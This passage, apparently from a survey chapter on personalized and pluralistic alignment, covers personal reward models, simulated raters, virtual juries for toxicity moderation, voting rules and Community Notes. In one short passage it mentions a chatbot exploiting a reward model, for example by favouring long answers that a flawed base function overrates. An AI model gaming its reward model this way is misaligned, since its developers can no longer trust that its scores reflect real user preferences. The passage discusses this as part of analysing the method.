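The team compared four versions of Llama 3.1, an open model:

1. The original 8-billion-parameter chatbot, without further training.
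2. A pooled version, which the team fine-tuned on every PRISM participant's preferences together.
3. A personal version with the same training data, plus ten learned vectors for each person that go in front of the prompt. Like LoRe's weights, these vectors come from mixing a set of shared components in different proportions.
4. A prompted version without further training, whose instructions described the participant's demographics or gave a summary of their past preferences.

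Each participant had four sessions. Three covered subjects from the original study, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing, which the original study had not included. A participant typed an opening message, saw one reply from each of the four versions and picked a favorite without knowing which was which. They then talked to all four versions for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and said how much they would pay for each.

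| Version | Picked as best opening reply | Rating compared with the original (0–100 scale) | Extra amount they would pay per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | 0 | $0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

People preferred the personal version to the original, but most of that preference came from fine-tuning on human feedback in general. The personal version beat the pooled one by about 1.5 points on the rating scale, a small but statistically significant difference. In the rankings after the conversations, the two did not differ significantly. Describing the person in the model's instructions made it worse than giving no description, though the team used small models and did not optimize the prompts. The replies written with a description were also the shortest, and participants tended to pick longer ones.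 An extra 100 characters in the opening reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant picked it.

Both fine-tuned versions wrote longer replies than the original, which also explains part of their success. After the team adjusted for length, the personal version kept a significant lead over the original on all three main measures, while the pooled version's lead shrank more. The personal vectors therefore probably captured something about individuals besides a general preference for long answers.

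Kirk's team suggest that the pooled version came so close partly because different people ask about different things, and a pooled model can learn which kind of answer goes with which kind of question. If participants returned with the same interests and habits of phrasing, the model could infer a good deal about them from their prompts. Individual vectors would then matter most when two people send the same prompt but want different answers, as happens when a virtual jury judges one comment.

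The new topic, emotional wellbeing, showed the same pattern. The fine-tuned versions had at least as large an advantage there as on the topics in the training data, which is encouraging evidence that training on preferences transfers. It is weaker evidence that an individual's own tastes transfer, because the personal version's advantage over the pooled one was already small. The study also tested chatbots rather than reward models, and a reward model might predict a person's choices better than a chatbot fulfils their wishes.

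Over two years, the share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, but 92% agreed that the description of a good AI system they had written in 2023 still reflected their preferences. This suggests that a record of someone's preferences may stay useful for some time, although agreeing with an old description is easier than making the same judgment again.

### Where simulated participants went wrong

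The team also ran the whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o received the person's demographics, their description of good AI behavior and their account of their own values, but none of their ratings, so this tested how well it could predict new raters from what they say about themselves. In one condition, GPT-4o ranked the four conversations the real person had held. In the other, it held its own conversations and ranked those.

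| | Agreement with the person's first choice | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o ranking the person's own conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |
| Chance | 25% | 0 |

At the population level, the simulated participants' strength of preference for each of the four versions correlated at 0.98 or more with the real participants', although a comparison of only four versions is not a severe test. In the first condition, the simulation still ranked the pooled version above the personal one, reversing the small difference the study was designed to measure.

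The simulation was much less accurate about individuals. In the second condition, it named the right favorite 32.3% of the time. Always naming the personal version, which requires no information about anyone, would have been right 31.8% of the time for the opening replies.

Users simulated by GPT-4o also behaved differently from real participants. Real participants ranked the version in the first position best 24.1% of the time and the one in the last position best 28.6% of the time. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. It chose topics such as universal basic income and remote work, while people brought up abortion, immigration and events after GPT-4o's training ended. Simulated users varied less from one another than people did and agreed with the chatbot more readily.

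These results matter for much of the evidence for personal reward models, because the tests in which VPL, Shenfeld's method and max-min training did best used language models or scoring rules in place of people. Like LoRe's test on simulated users, those tests can't show that people's preferences have the structure the designers assumed. But GPT-4o is an older model, and Kirk's team note that researchers have since trained more realistic simulators, so the gap may be a different size for those.

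### More raters or more answers from each

A developer who can collect a fixed number of judgments has to decide how to divide them among raters. Barreto and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much worse a model trained on a panel of raters can be than the best model of its kind for the whole population. The bound depends on the number of raters, m, and the number of answers from each, n.

The reason both matter is that a model's measured error varies for two reasons. Some raters are harder to predict than others, and any one rater is easier to predict on some items than on others. If B is the variance between raters and W is the average variance within a rater, then the variance of the average error is

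B/m + W/(m × n)

Collecting more answers per rater shrinks only the second term. Suppose a model's error rate on comparisons averages 30% across raters, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Then B is 0.01 and W is 0.20.

| Raters | Answers from each | Typical error in the measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | unlimited | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.7 points |
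| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 points |

Ten raters who each give unlimited answers are a worse guide to the population than 100 raters who each give ten. With a fixed panel, some error always remains, and Barreto's limit is lowest when every answer comes from a different rater. By this reasoning, the toxicity set, with thousands of raters, is better for generalizing to new raters than the Reddit summaries, with only 40. In Dong's comparison, with five users and the same B, the uncertainty is at least 4.5 points however many comparisons each user makes, so a method that scores a few points higher on those users might not do so on others.

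Developers of personal models can't follow the advice all the way to one answer per rater, though. Without other information about the raters, those comparisons would in effect be anonymous, and learning what divides people takes several answers from at least some of them. The limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate models, so a developer can use a much more flexible kind of model without needing many more raters.

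The raters must also differ in ways that reveal the model's errors. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies personal reward models built as weighted sums of shared functions and asks when learning them is efficient. If everyone on a panel gives equal weight to detail and warmth, their choices depend only on the sum of the two scores. A model that gives a response 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, when the true scores are 0 and 2, would still predict all their choices correctly. A rater who cares mostly about detail would expose the mistake.

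Kang's condition, called user diversity, requires users' weights to vary enough to expose every mistake that could change which response is best for a user. It is sufficient for the weight vectors together to span every direction in which the shared functions' outputs can vary. If the two functions are detail and warmth, for example, two raters who weight them in different proportions are enough in principle. With ten functions, the panel needs at least ten raters whose weight vectors are linearly independent.

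Kang studies a chatbot that keeps learning while it serves people and always acts on its current best estimate. Its regret is the total reward users lose when it recommends something other than their best response. If the diversity condition holds, regret stays below a fixed limit however long the chatbot runs. If the condition fails, even the best learner in a broad class can face users for whom regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of interactions, so each tenfold increase in use adds at least about the same loss again.

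The paper also links efficient learning from a fixed set of past comparisons to diversity, but its theorem for that case does not assume the diversity condition. It assumes only some regularity conditions, including that every user's best response beats the rest by a fixed margin. This rules out near-ties, where real raters contradict themselves most.

Kang tested the prediction only in simulation, with ten users and ten shared functions, in a case where the condition held. Regret accumulated early and then almost stopped growing. The simulation ran for 400,000 interactions, or about 40,000 per user, which is far more than any panel supplies. The theorems also cover a fixed set of users, so they do not establish how well the learned functions would serve a new user whose weights lie outside the panel's range.

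## Composing a virtual jury

However accurately a model predicts raters, a developer still has to decide which raters to predict. In jury learning, Gordon and colleagues' method, the developer states this choice explicitly by specifying the jury's composition. The software then predicts how that jury would rate each comment.

### Twelve seats and a hundred juries

The default jury has twelve seats, the usual number in American courts. A verdict on a comment takes five steps:

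1. The designer fills in a sheet for each seat. A sheet can ask for one trait, such as "conservative", or several at once, such as a Black LGBTQ+ woman. It can also name a particular rater.
2. The software draws a rater at random for each seat from the people in the dataset who fit its sheet.
3. The rater model predicts how each of the twelve would rate the comment, from 0 to 4.
4. The software averages the twelve predictions. The threshold for "toxic" is 1, the rating that stands for "slightly toxic". For a yes-or-no question, it takes a majority vote instead.
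5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has 100 juries with the same composition but different members. The median of the 100 averages is the verdict.

Taking the median across juries protects the verdict against an unlucky draw and against errors about a few people. If the designer reserves six of 12 seats for women and the dataset contains 60 women, each woman sits on about one jury in ten. If the model predicts a 4 for a woman who would really give a 0, the average of each of her juries rises by 4/12, or 0.33. The other juries, about 90% of the total, stay the same, so the median hardly moves.

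This protection weakens when few raters match a jury sheet. If the dataset had only eight women, the same woman would sit on three in four juries, and the error about her could move the median by nearly the full 0.33. A rater the designer picks by name sits on all 100 juries. The interface blocks any group with too few raters to fill its seats, but a group that passes this check can still be small enough for one bad prediction to matter.

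Resampling can't remove an error the model makes for every juror. If the model misses a comment's sarcasm and every prediction is 0.3 too high, all 100 averages are 0.3 too high, and so is their median. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the median is less effective against such systematic errors. Judging by their accuracy test, some of the model's error is probably systematic.

When many raters fit each sheet, the median is close to the average of the groups' mean predictions, weighted by each group's number of seats. The designer could calculate that average without drawing any juries, but drawing them also shows the spread of verdicts. For example, the software might report that 85% of the juries found a comment toxic and 15% did not.

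The spread measures how much the verdict depends on who fills the seats, not how likely it is to match what those people would really say. Suppose predictions within each group have a standard deviation of 0.6. The averages of twelve-person juries then have a standard deviation of about 0.17, and an 85% majority means the typical jury is only about 0.18 above the threshold. In the accuracy test, the predicted average for ten real raters was off by 0.27 on average, so a real jury could easily have ruled the other way. Quadrupling every group's seats, to 48 in total, would raise the majority from 85% to about 98%, although the predictions for each person would be no more accurate.

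### Juries that depend on the comment

A designer can also vary the jury's composition by comment. Gordon and colleagues call this a conditional jury and compare it to peer review, where each paper gets reviewers who know its subject. In their example, six seats stay the same for every comment, and the other six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" and to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". Software that sorts comments by topic could replace the hashtags.

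Because of the rule, two similar comments can get different verdicts. Suppose the six permanent jurors and the six default jurors would each rate a comment 0.8 on average, while six women would rate it 1.3. With the hashtag, the jury's average is 1.05 and the comment counts as toxic. Without it, the average is 0.8 and it doesn't. An author who knows the rule can avoid the stricter jury by leaving out the hashtag. Sorting comments by topic is harder to evade but also makes mistakes, as Fleisig's team found with their software for identifying the groups a comment may harm.

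### The smallest change that flips a verdict

The designer, or someone whose comment the filter has removed, may want to know how much the verdict depended on the jury's composition. Gordon and colleagues answer this with a counterfactual jury, the composition closest to the current one that would reverse the decision. Let pₖ be the number of seats that group k has now, p*ₖ the number it has on the new jury, and sₖ the group's predicted score. For a comment that the current jury finds non-toxic, the search is a quadratic program:

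minimize Σₖ (pₖ − p*ₖ)²

subject to Σₖ p*ₖ = 12, (1/12) Σₖ p*ₖsₖ > 1, and every p*ₖ a whole number of at least 0.

Suppose three groups have predicted toxicity scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.8, and hold 6, 4 and 2 seats on a jury. The jury's average is (6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 1.8) / 12 = 10.2 / 12 = 0.85, which is below the threshold of 1, so the verdict is that the comment is not toxic. To flip the verdict, the total has to rise by more than 1.8, from 10.2 to above 12. Moving a seat from the first group to the third adds 1.3, and moving one from the second to the third adds 0.9. Neither move is enough alone, but together they add 2.2 and flip the verdict.

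| Seats for the three groups | Sum of squared changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 2 (current) | 0 | 0.85 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 2 | 0.96 |
| 4, 5, 3 | 6 | 0.99 |
| 5, 3, 4 | 6 | 1.03 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 8 | 1.07 |

The nearest jury that flips the verdict has 5, 3 and 4 seats. A jury with four seats for each group also flips it. Both reassign two seats, but the 5, 3, 4 jury takes one from each of two groups, while the 4, 4, 4 jury takes both from the first group. The sum of squared changes is therefore smaller for the 5, 3, 4 jury (1 + 1 + 4 = 6) than for the 4, 4, 4 jury (4 + 0 + 4 = 8). If distance were the number of seats reassigned, the two juries would be equally close.

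Gordon and colleagues say convex optimization can solve the search, which is true if seats can be fractions. The best fractional jury here gives the three groups about 4.85, 3.66 and 3.49 seats. Rounding to 5, 4 and 3 gives a jury that does not flip the verdict. With three groups, a computer can check all 91 possible juries. With 20 groups there are about 141 million, and a solver that handles whole numbers is more practical.

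No counterfactual jury exists if every group's score is 1 or lower, because the jury's average can't exceed the highest group score. When one does exist, it may reverse the decision only narrowly. If predictions within each group have a standard deviation of 0.6, as before, about 58% of juries drawn with 5, 3 and 4 seats would find the comment toxic, compared with about 19% for the original composition. A shared prediction error of just over 0.15 would also reverse the original verdict without any change of seats, and the search doesn't detect this.

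### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon's team wanted to know what juries people would compose, and whether those juries would change a filter's decisions. They recruited 18 volunteer moderators, 17 of them from the chat platform Discord, and paid each $40 to design a jury for an imaginary social network. Each moderator saw sample comments from the toxicity set and filled twelve seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The team analysed 16 of the juries, because the other two moderators had used the option "other" to mean "anyone".

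The team compared the moderators' juries with the average make-up of the people who rated each comment in the dataset, which is the jury a pooled classifier implicitly uses. That jury is 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times its share of non-White jurors, or about nine of the twelve seats, and 31.5 times its share of nonbinary jurors. The second ratio is so large mainly because the dataset contains so few nonbinary raters. If they make up about half a percent, as in the sample Orlikowski's team took from the same data, 31.5 times their share is about two seats.

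Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they had aimed for diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments attacked. The form may have encouraged this because it listed seven options for race. A moderator who spread the twelve seats evenly across them would have given about ten to non-White jurors.

The team then ran the moderators' juries on test comments and compared the verdicts with those of an ordinary classifier trained on pooled labels. On average, a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of the classifier's decisions on whether a comment was toxic, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points between moderators.

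This figure overstates or understates the effect of the moderators' choices by an unknown amount, because the juries differed from the classifier both in composition and in using a model that predicts individual raters. Some decisions would probably have changed even with a jury that matched the dataset's make-up. Using the same model for that jury and the moderators' juries, and counting the decisions that differ between them, would isolate the effect of the moderators' choices.

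The comments that flipped were more divisive. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest. This is expected, because comments that divide raters tend to have averages near the threshold, where any change of model or jury can flip them.

Sixteen juries are enough to show that these moderators wanted a very different panel from the one in the dataset, because the difference was large and nearly all of them shared it. The sample also supports a rough estimate of the flip rate for similar moderators, with a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points. It can't show what moderators in general would choose, since all 18 were under 35 and came from a few platforms. The moderators never saw how their juries ruled, and they might have changed the seats if they had. No one judged whether the new decisions were better.

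### Choosing among several responses

Freedman's proposed pipeline, Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, uses a virtual jury to choose a chatbot's response. A language model writes several candidate responses to a question. Each juror is a personal reward model built from shared base functions, and it ranks the candidates by their scores. A voting rule then uses these rankings to pick the response the chatbot gives. The designer can change the jury or the voting rule without retraining the chatbot.

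Freedman compares four voting rules:

- **Plurality.** Each juror votes for their top response, and the one with the most votes wins.
- **Borda count.** This is the rule implicit in pooled training, under which a response earns a point for every rival that a juror ranks below it.
- **Instant runoff.** The response with the fewest first places drops out, and its voters count for their next choice. This repeats until one response is left. If two responses tie for the fewest, Freedman's version works through each elimination separately and keeps every winner.
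- **Copeland's method.** Each response meets every other in a head-to-head majority vote, and the one with the best record wins.

The four rules can disagree even when the jurors and their rankings stay the same. Suppose 30 jurors rank a traditional, an egalitarian and a compromise response like this:

| Jurors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | traditional | compromise | egalitarian |
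| 10 | egalitarian | compromise | traditional |
| 5 | compromise | traditional | egalitarian |
| 3 | compromise | egalitarian | traditional |

Under plurality, the traditional response wins with 12 votes. Under instant runoff, the compromise drops out with 8 votes, and the traditional response beats the egalitarian one by 17 to 13. Under Borda count, the compromise wins with 38 points, against 29 for the traditional response and 23 for the egalitarian one. It also wins under Copeland's method, because it beats the traditional response by 18 to 12 and the egalitarian one by 20 to 10. Plurality and instant runoff favour a response that many jurors rank first, while Borda count and Copeland's method favour one that most jurors rank fairly high.

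The voting rule also affects the margin of victory, which is the number of votes that would have to change to alter the outcome (*Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice*, 2017). In the example, the plurality winner would change if two jurors switched from the traditional to the egalitarian response, but four jurors would have to change their minds to give the traditional response a majority over the compromise.

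Freedman uses instant runoff as her main rule because adding near-copies of a response doesn't affect the result, and language models often write several versions of the same answer. Suppose the example had two wordings of the traditional response, each the first choice of six jurors. Under plurality, the egalitarian response would win with 10 votes. Under instant runoff, the votes for whichever wording dropped out first would transfer to the other, and the traditional response would still win.

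### How the winner depended on the rule

To test the pipeline, Freedman simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Her base functions are six moral concerns from a psychology questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. She chose typical weights for two kinds of juror in each century, such as progressives and conservatives in the 21st, and drew each juror's weights at random around them. The jurors voted on ten candidate answers to each of three questions. Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers, and two separate copies of it rated how strongly each answer upheld or rejected the six concerns.

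Each jury had 30 members, and Freedman drew each jury 200 times. Juries from a single century elected the same response under all four rules in seven of nine cases. A mixed jury, with ten members from each century, did so on only one of three questions. The table shows the mixed jury's most frequent winner and how many of the 200 draws it won.

| Question | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda count | Copeland |
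|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should women have the same rights as men? | No, heaven set men above women (55%) | The same (67%) | Grant the vote in orderly steps (66%) | The same (66%) |
| Is marriage a lifelong union with the husband at its head? | Yes, he governs as a king does (47%) | The same (41%) | Yes, he has earned the final word but should listen (70%) | The same (80%) |
| Should the state punish accused witches? | Yes, it is the magistrate's duty (63%) | The same (88%) | The same (93%) | The same (81%) |

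On the first two questions, the results follow the pattern in the 30-juror example. Multiplying the typical weights by the responses' ratings shows why. On the question about women's rights, four of the six kinds of juror would give these rewards:

| Typical juror | Heaven set men above women | Grant the vote in orderly steps | Full rights without conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16th-century traditionalist | 7.2 | 3.1 | −4.0 |
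| 20th-century traditionalist | 4.2 | 3.8 | −1.2 |
| 20th-century liberal | −1.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 21st-century progressive | −3.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 |

Every kind of juror gives the gradual answer a positive reward, so many jurors rank it second or third. Few of the 16th-century jurors rank it first. They mostly put the traditional answer first, which gives it enough first-place votes to win under plurality and instant runoff.

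The outcome depends on which jurors are drawn as well as on the voting rule. Under instant runoff, the most frequent winner on marriage won in only 41% of the draws, so a new jury with the same composition would usually choose something else. Reporting the choice of a single jury would hide this variation, as would reporting a toxicity verdict without its spread across juries.

The experiment deliberately includes near-copies of some answers, but it hardly tests the advantage of instant runoff. Claude rated the three versions of the traditional answer on women's rights identically, except that one scores a point higher on loyalty. Any juror who values loyalty prefers that version, so the three don't split the vote. The three answers in favour of punishing witches don't split it either, because one scores at least as high as the others on every concern.

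All the jurors in these results are simulated, and Freedman states that she set their weights by hand rather than estimating them from historical data. She also notes that the way she built a single-century jury largely determines its winner. The pipeline estimated each juror's weights from the juror's answers to 20 comparisons, and the estimated models put 86–91% of response pairs in the same order as the true weights. Estimation was easier than it would be for real raters, because the simulated jurors' choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and their preferences were generated by the same base functions used to estimate their weights.

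The witchcraft question shows how much such jurors can differ from real people. The 20th-century jury also elected the answer that calls for punishing witches, under all four rules. Half of its members are traditionalists who give weight to authority and purity, and that answer scores high on both. A real traditionalist of the 1950s could share those values without believing in witches. The model cannot represent this difference because its six base functions measure moral concerns, not factual beliefs.

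### Which rules tolerate prediction errors

A virtual jury votes with predicted rankings, which always contain errors. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee et al., 2019) examines which voting rules usually give the same result on predicted rankings as on the true ones. The work began with a nonprofit that must decide which of hundreds of organizations should receive each food donation. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each made about 100 comparisons between possible recipients, and the team trained a model of each person. The models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly.

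Kahng and colleagues assume that each voter has a true ranking of the alternatives and that the model predicts a noisy copy of it. The probability of a copy shrinks by a constant factor for each pair it puts in the wrong order. They prove that Borda count is robust to this noise. If one alternative's true Borda score is moderately higher than another's, the chance that Borda count on the predicted rankings reverses their order falls exponentially as the number of voters grows.

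They also prove that a large family of rules based on pairwise majorities, which includes Copeland's method, is not robust in this sense. For example, suppose 51 of 100 voters rank X just above Y, and the other 49 rank Y at the top and X near the bottom, so X has the true majority. If the models get close pairs right 75% of the time and distant pairs right nearly always, they predict that only about 38 voters prefer X, so Y wins the predicted majority. More voters would not help, because nearly all the errors favour Y. Borda count puts Y well ahead in both the true and the predicted rankings, because it counts how far apart voters place the two.

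A designer who wants a jury's choice to hold up despite prediction errors therefore has a reason to use Borda count. But it has the weaknesses that Siththaranjan's and Shirali's teams found in pooled training, such as a winner that can change with the list of candidates. Instant runoff handles near-copies of a candidate better, but the two theorems don't cover it. The choice of rule depends on whether bad predictions or a lopsided list of candidates is the bigger risk.

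The proof for Borda count assumes that the errors about different voters are independent. A jury of personal reward models can violate this assumption because all its members share the same base functions. Freedman suggests, without testing it, that a chatbot would find it harder to exploit a diverse jury than a single pooled reward model, because a flaw in one juror's model would have little effect on the vote. This holds for a flaw in one juror's weights. But if a base function wrongly scores long answers higher, the error affects every juror who gives that function a positive weight, and neither a larger jury nor Borda count would remove it.

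### Replacing jurors as values change

A jury recruited once will gradually stop representing the population if people's values change. Freedman proposes a sliding-window jury to prevent this. In each period, such as a year, the developer recruits N new raters, collects a few comparisons from each, and fits their weights while keeping the base functions fixed. The jury consists of everyone recruited in the last ω periods.

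She proves a limit on how far this jury can be from the current population. Only the relative sizes of a juror's weights affect their ranking, so she represents each person by the direction of their weight vector, a point on a sphere of radius 1. The distance between the jury and the population is the smallest average distance that the points of one would have to move to match the other. It is at most the sum of three terms:

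distance ≤ estimation + sampling + (ω − 1)δ / 2

Estimation error is the average distance between jurors' fitted directions and their true ones. Asking each juror more questions reduces it, but recruiting more jurors doesn't. Sampling error arises because a limited number of jurors can't match a whole population exactly, and it shrinks as the jury grows.

The last term is staleness. If the population can move by at most δ in one period, a juror recruited j periods ago comes from a population at most jδ away from the current one. Jurors were recruited between 0 and ω − 1 periods ago, so this distance averages at most (ω − 1)δ/2. A longer window gives a larger jury, but its members were recruited longer ago on average.

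With six base functions, the sampling error should be roughly proportional to one over the fifth root of the number of jurors, so halving the error takes about 32 times as many jurors. Freedman expects this rate for her jury but does not prove it. Suppose the sampling error is exactly one over the fifth root of the number of jurors, the developer recruits 100 raters a year, and δ is 0.05.

| Window | Jurors | Sampling | Staleness | Sum |
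|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 years | 300 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 10 years | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

A three-year window is best here, but only slightly better than replacing the whole jury every year. If values changed more slowly, a longer window would be better. A developer would have to estimate δ from repeated surveys of the population, which would also have sampling error.

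The limit applies only to values that the base functions can express, so the error given by the formula would leave out any new concern that none of them measures. A small distance also does not guarantee the right winner, because a slight change in the jury can flip a close vote. Freedman did not run the sliding window in her experiments, which drew juries at random from the three simulated centuries.

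### A jury of real raters' models, tested on readers

Community Notes lets users of the social network X write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X displays a note only if enough raters with different views find it helpful, and 91% of posts with a proposed note never get one displayed. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o mini to combine the existing notes on a post into 100 candidate notes, and a virtual jury built from models of real people to choose among them.

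De and colleagues' rater model represents each person by two numbers computed from their past ratings. One measures how readily the person rates notes as helpful, and the other measures their viewpoint. A neural network uses these numbers and the texts of the post and note to predict how likely the person is to call the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. They trained it on 2.1 million ratings and tested it on later ones.

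For each juror, the software draws a rating at random according to the predicted probabilities. Suppose 100 jurors each have a 50% probability of rating a note "helpful", 30% "somewhat helpful" and 20% "not helpful". If the software always chose the most likely rating, all 100 would rate the note helpful. Drawing at random gives a split of about 50, 30 and 20, which is closer to how real raters would divide. The team found that random draws made the predicted scores of notes significantly more accurate.

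De's team sample jurors at random from all Community Notes raters and balance viewpoints when they combine the ratings. Their method, which X also uses, separates a note's general appeal from its appeal to one side. Suppose raters fall into two camps, and a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. Note A averages 1 in the first camp and 0 in the second, while note B averages 0.7 in both. On a jury with nine members from the first camp and three from the second, A has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.70. In a simplified version of X's method, A's general appeal is 0.5, halfway between the camps, and B's is 0.7, so B wins. The method would give the same result with six jurors from each camp. A designer who uses such a rule can be less exact about how many seats each camp gets, but has to decide which disagreement the rule should bridge.

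On posts from the test period, the jury's top choice was the note with the highest real score 70% of the time, compared with about 36% for a random guess. But a jury that chooses the best of 100 candidates tends to favour those the model overrates, so the team also had people judge the chosen notes. In blind comparisons on 100 posts, participants preferred the new note to the best existing one 75.2% of the time.

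Much of this preference could come from GPT-4o mini's writing. In a follow-up experiment, participants compared the chosen notes with summaries that the same model had written without the selection step, and rated the chosen note as more helpful 61.5% of the time. This is the best estimate of what the selection contributed, but it combines the effect of the jury's votes with that of software filters, which removed candidates that were too long, introduced new links, or contained opinion or biased language.

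## Who chooses the jury and what raters give up

De and colleagues drew their jurors at random from everyone who rates Community Notes. In jury learning the designer picks the jurors, which gives the designer a good deal of power over the verdict. Gordon and colleagues think that developers already have this power without noticing it, and that they should use it openly. Their argument runs as follows:

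1. On contested questions, much of the disagreement between raters is a real difference of opinion, not error.
2. A model that has to give one answer therefore sides with some raters against others, whether or not anyone chose them.
3. It is better to make that choice openly than to leave it to whoever happened to label the data.
4. So designers should state whose judgments count.

### Does the argument hold?

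There is good evidence that raters really do disagree about toxic comments. Gordon's team cite earlier work in which, on average, more than a third of raters disagreed with any decision to call a comment toxic, even after the researchers had allowed for random error. But the team also want to use juries for misinformation and medical diagnosis, where disagreement often means that somebody is wrong. In one study they cite, three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web pages they judged. Changing which groups are on the jury would not settle which pages were true.

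Disagreement between raters can follow their backgrounds and still be a mistake. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which people marked whether a text stated a particular medical relation. Medical experts wrongly marked the relation as stated more often than other people did, because they already knew it was real. So a pattern of disagreement is not enough to justify giving a group a seat on the jury. Juries suit questions about what people find offensive or what they want. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a doctor choosing between treatments, where the right choice depends on how the patient weighs quality of life.

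A model can report that 40% of raters would call a comment toxic without favouring anyone, but a filter has to remove the comment or leave it up, so its decision almost necessarily favours some raters over others. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compares each rater's labels in three datasets with the majority labels on the same texts, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 raters who labelled Reddit posts for disgust. In a dataset of positive and negative texts, about a third of the 1,481 raters also agreed very little with the majority.

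Differences between declared groups were much smaller. In the same dataset of positive and negative texts, kappa averaged 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters. That gap is statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. The gaps by gender and politics were not significant. Majority labels do favour some raters, but race is a weak predictor of which ones.

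In Gordon's moderator study, the pooled classifier was less accurate for the kinds of juror that moderators chose than for raters in general, with an MAE of 1.05 compared with 0.90. The jury predictor reduced the MAE for the chosen kinds of juror to 0.62.

Publishing the makeup of a jury lets people argue about it. Gordon and colleagues imagine an activist whose posts a filter keeps removing. She may suspect that the raters behind the filter had different politics from hers, but today she cannot find out. If the jury were published, she could check and ask for a different one. The team claim only that the procedure is fair, and compare it to procedural justice. An open jury can still reach bad verdicts if the predictions behind it are poor.

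Developers can also be open without a virtual jury, by recruiting the people whose judgments should count and documenting who they are. Gordon's team reply that few developers can afford a new dataset each time the relevant people change, and that many never learn they need one. Their point about cost is fair, but a virtual jury can include only people already in the dataset.

### Choosing jurors for their verdict

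A designer can choose jurors to get a particular verdict. Gordon and colleagues accept this, and say that a designer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. This can happen without bad motives. Three of the moderators in their study said they assigned seats partly by how much they expected a group to label as toxic what other groups would find toxic, which comes close to choosing jurors for their votes. Fleisig and colleagues add that a designer's own background can bias the selection, and that some designers won't recognize which group a comment attacks. Searching for a counterfactual jury makes manipulation easier, because it shows the designer which seats to change to reverse a decision.

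Gordon's team propose three safeguards. Organizations should disclose the composition of their juries to the people affected. Those people should be able to object, much as lawyers in the United States can bring a Batson challenge when they think the other side has removed a juror on forbidden grounds, such as race. Organizations should also put a copy of the jury software online, so anyone can see how other juries would have ruled.

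In court, a judge who works for neither side rules on a Batson challenge. The proposal doesn't specify who would do this for a platform's jury, and a platform that ruled on objections to its own choices would have little reason to accept them. A published composition can also mislead. "Six women and six men" leaves out that the women in the dataset are mostly young, and where the platform set the threshold for "toxic". The public copy is the most useful of the three safeguards because outsiders can test it without the platform's cooperation, but it would also let spammers reword a message until it passes.

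A platform might also use the jury to avoid blame, by presenting an unpopular removal as the jury's decision instead of taking a position itself. Gordon and colleagues trace this risk to their method leaving open who composes the jury and how its verdicts fit into the rest of moderation, such as which comments go to a jury and what happens when a human moderator disagrees with it. They hold that the organization remains responsible for whatever its classifier does. Nothing in the software enforces this, but publishing the jury's composition at least records that the platform chose it. A platform with a pooled classifier can more easily attribute the makeup of its panel to chance in recruitment.

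### Votes that nobody cast

Jurors in a court hear the case and discuss it before they vote, but a juror in jury learning is typically someone who rated 20 comments for pay and never saw the one the jury is judging. The rater cannot ask for context, abstain or be persuaded by another juror.

Gordon and colleagues reply that they borrow only two features of real juries, a group of voters in place of a single decision-maker and a process for selecting them. They leave out deliberation, which can push groups towards more extreme views. The reply is reasonable as long as platforms describe the verdict accurately. In their example output, 58% of a jury "are predicted to agree" that a comment is toxic, so it would be false for a platform to say that a jury found the comment toxic.

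Rater models learn from judgments that people made quickly and alone, without deliberation, so a predicted vote is at best an estimate of someone's first reaction. When Blair and colleagues had people reflect on what counts as respectful behaviour, several changed their definition. Predicted votes are therefore better suited to estimating whether a comment would offend people than to deciding a platform's policy.

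The people affected by prediction errors also have trouble noticing them. If a model wrongly predicts that a Muslim rater would find an insult to Islam harmless, that rater never learns of the vote, and neither do the people the designer meant her to represent. Gordon's team acknowledge that misrepresenting minority views can do substantial harm. They recommend reporting accuracy separately for each group, training models to do well on every group, and including the people represented when auditing the models.

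These checks can find errors that affect a whole group, but they may miss errors about a person whose views are unusual for their group. The most direct check would be to show raters their own predicted votes and let them correct any mistakes. To contact raters years later, the developer would have to keep the details that link their answers to their names.

### What the data can reveal

To choose jurors by group, a developer has to store each person's answers together with their traits. In the toxicity dataset, these traits include race, gender, sexual orientation, the importance of religion, parental status and politics. The dataset contains no names, but a person's combination of traits can be enough to identify them.

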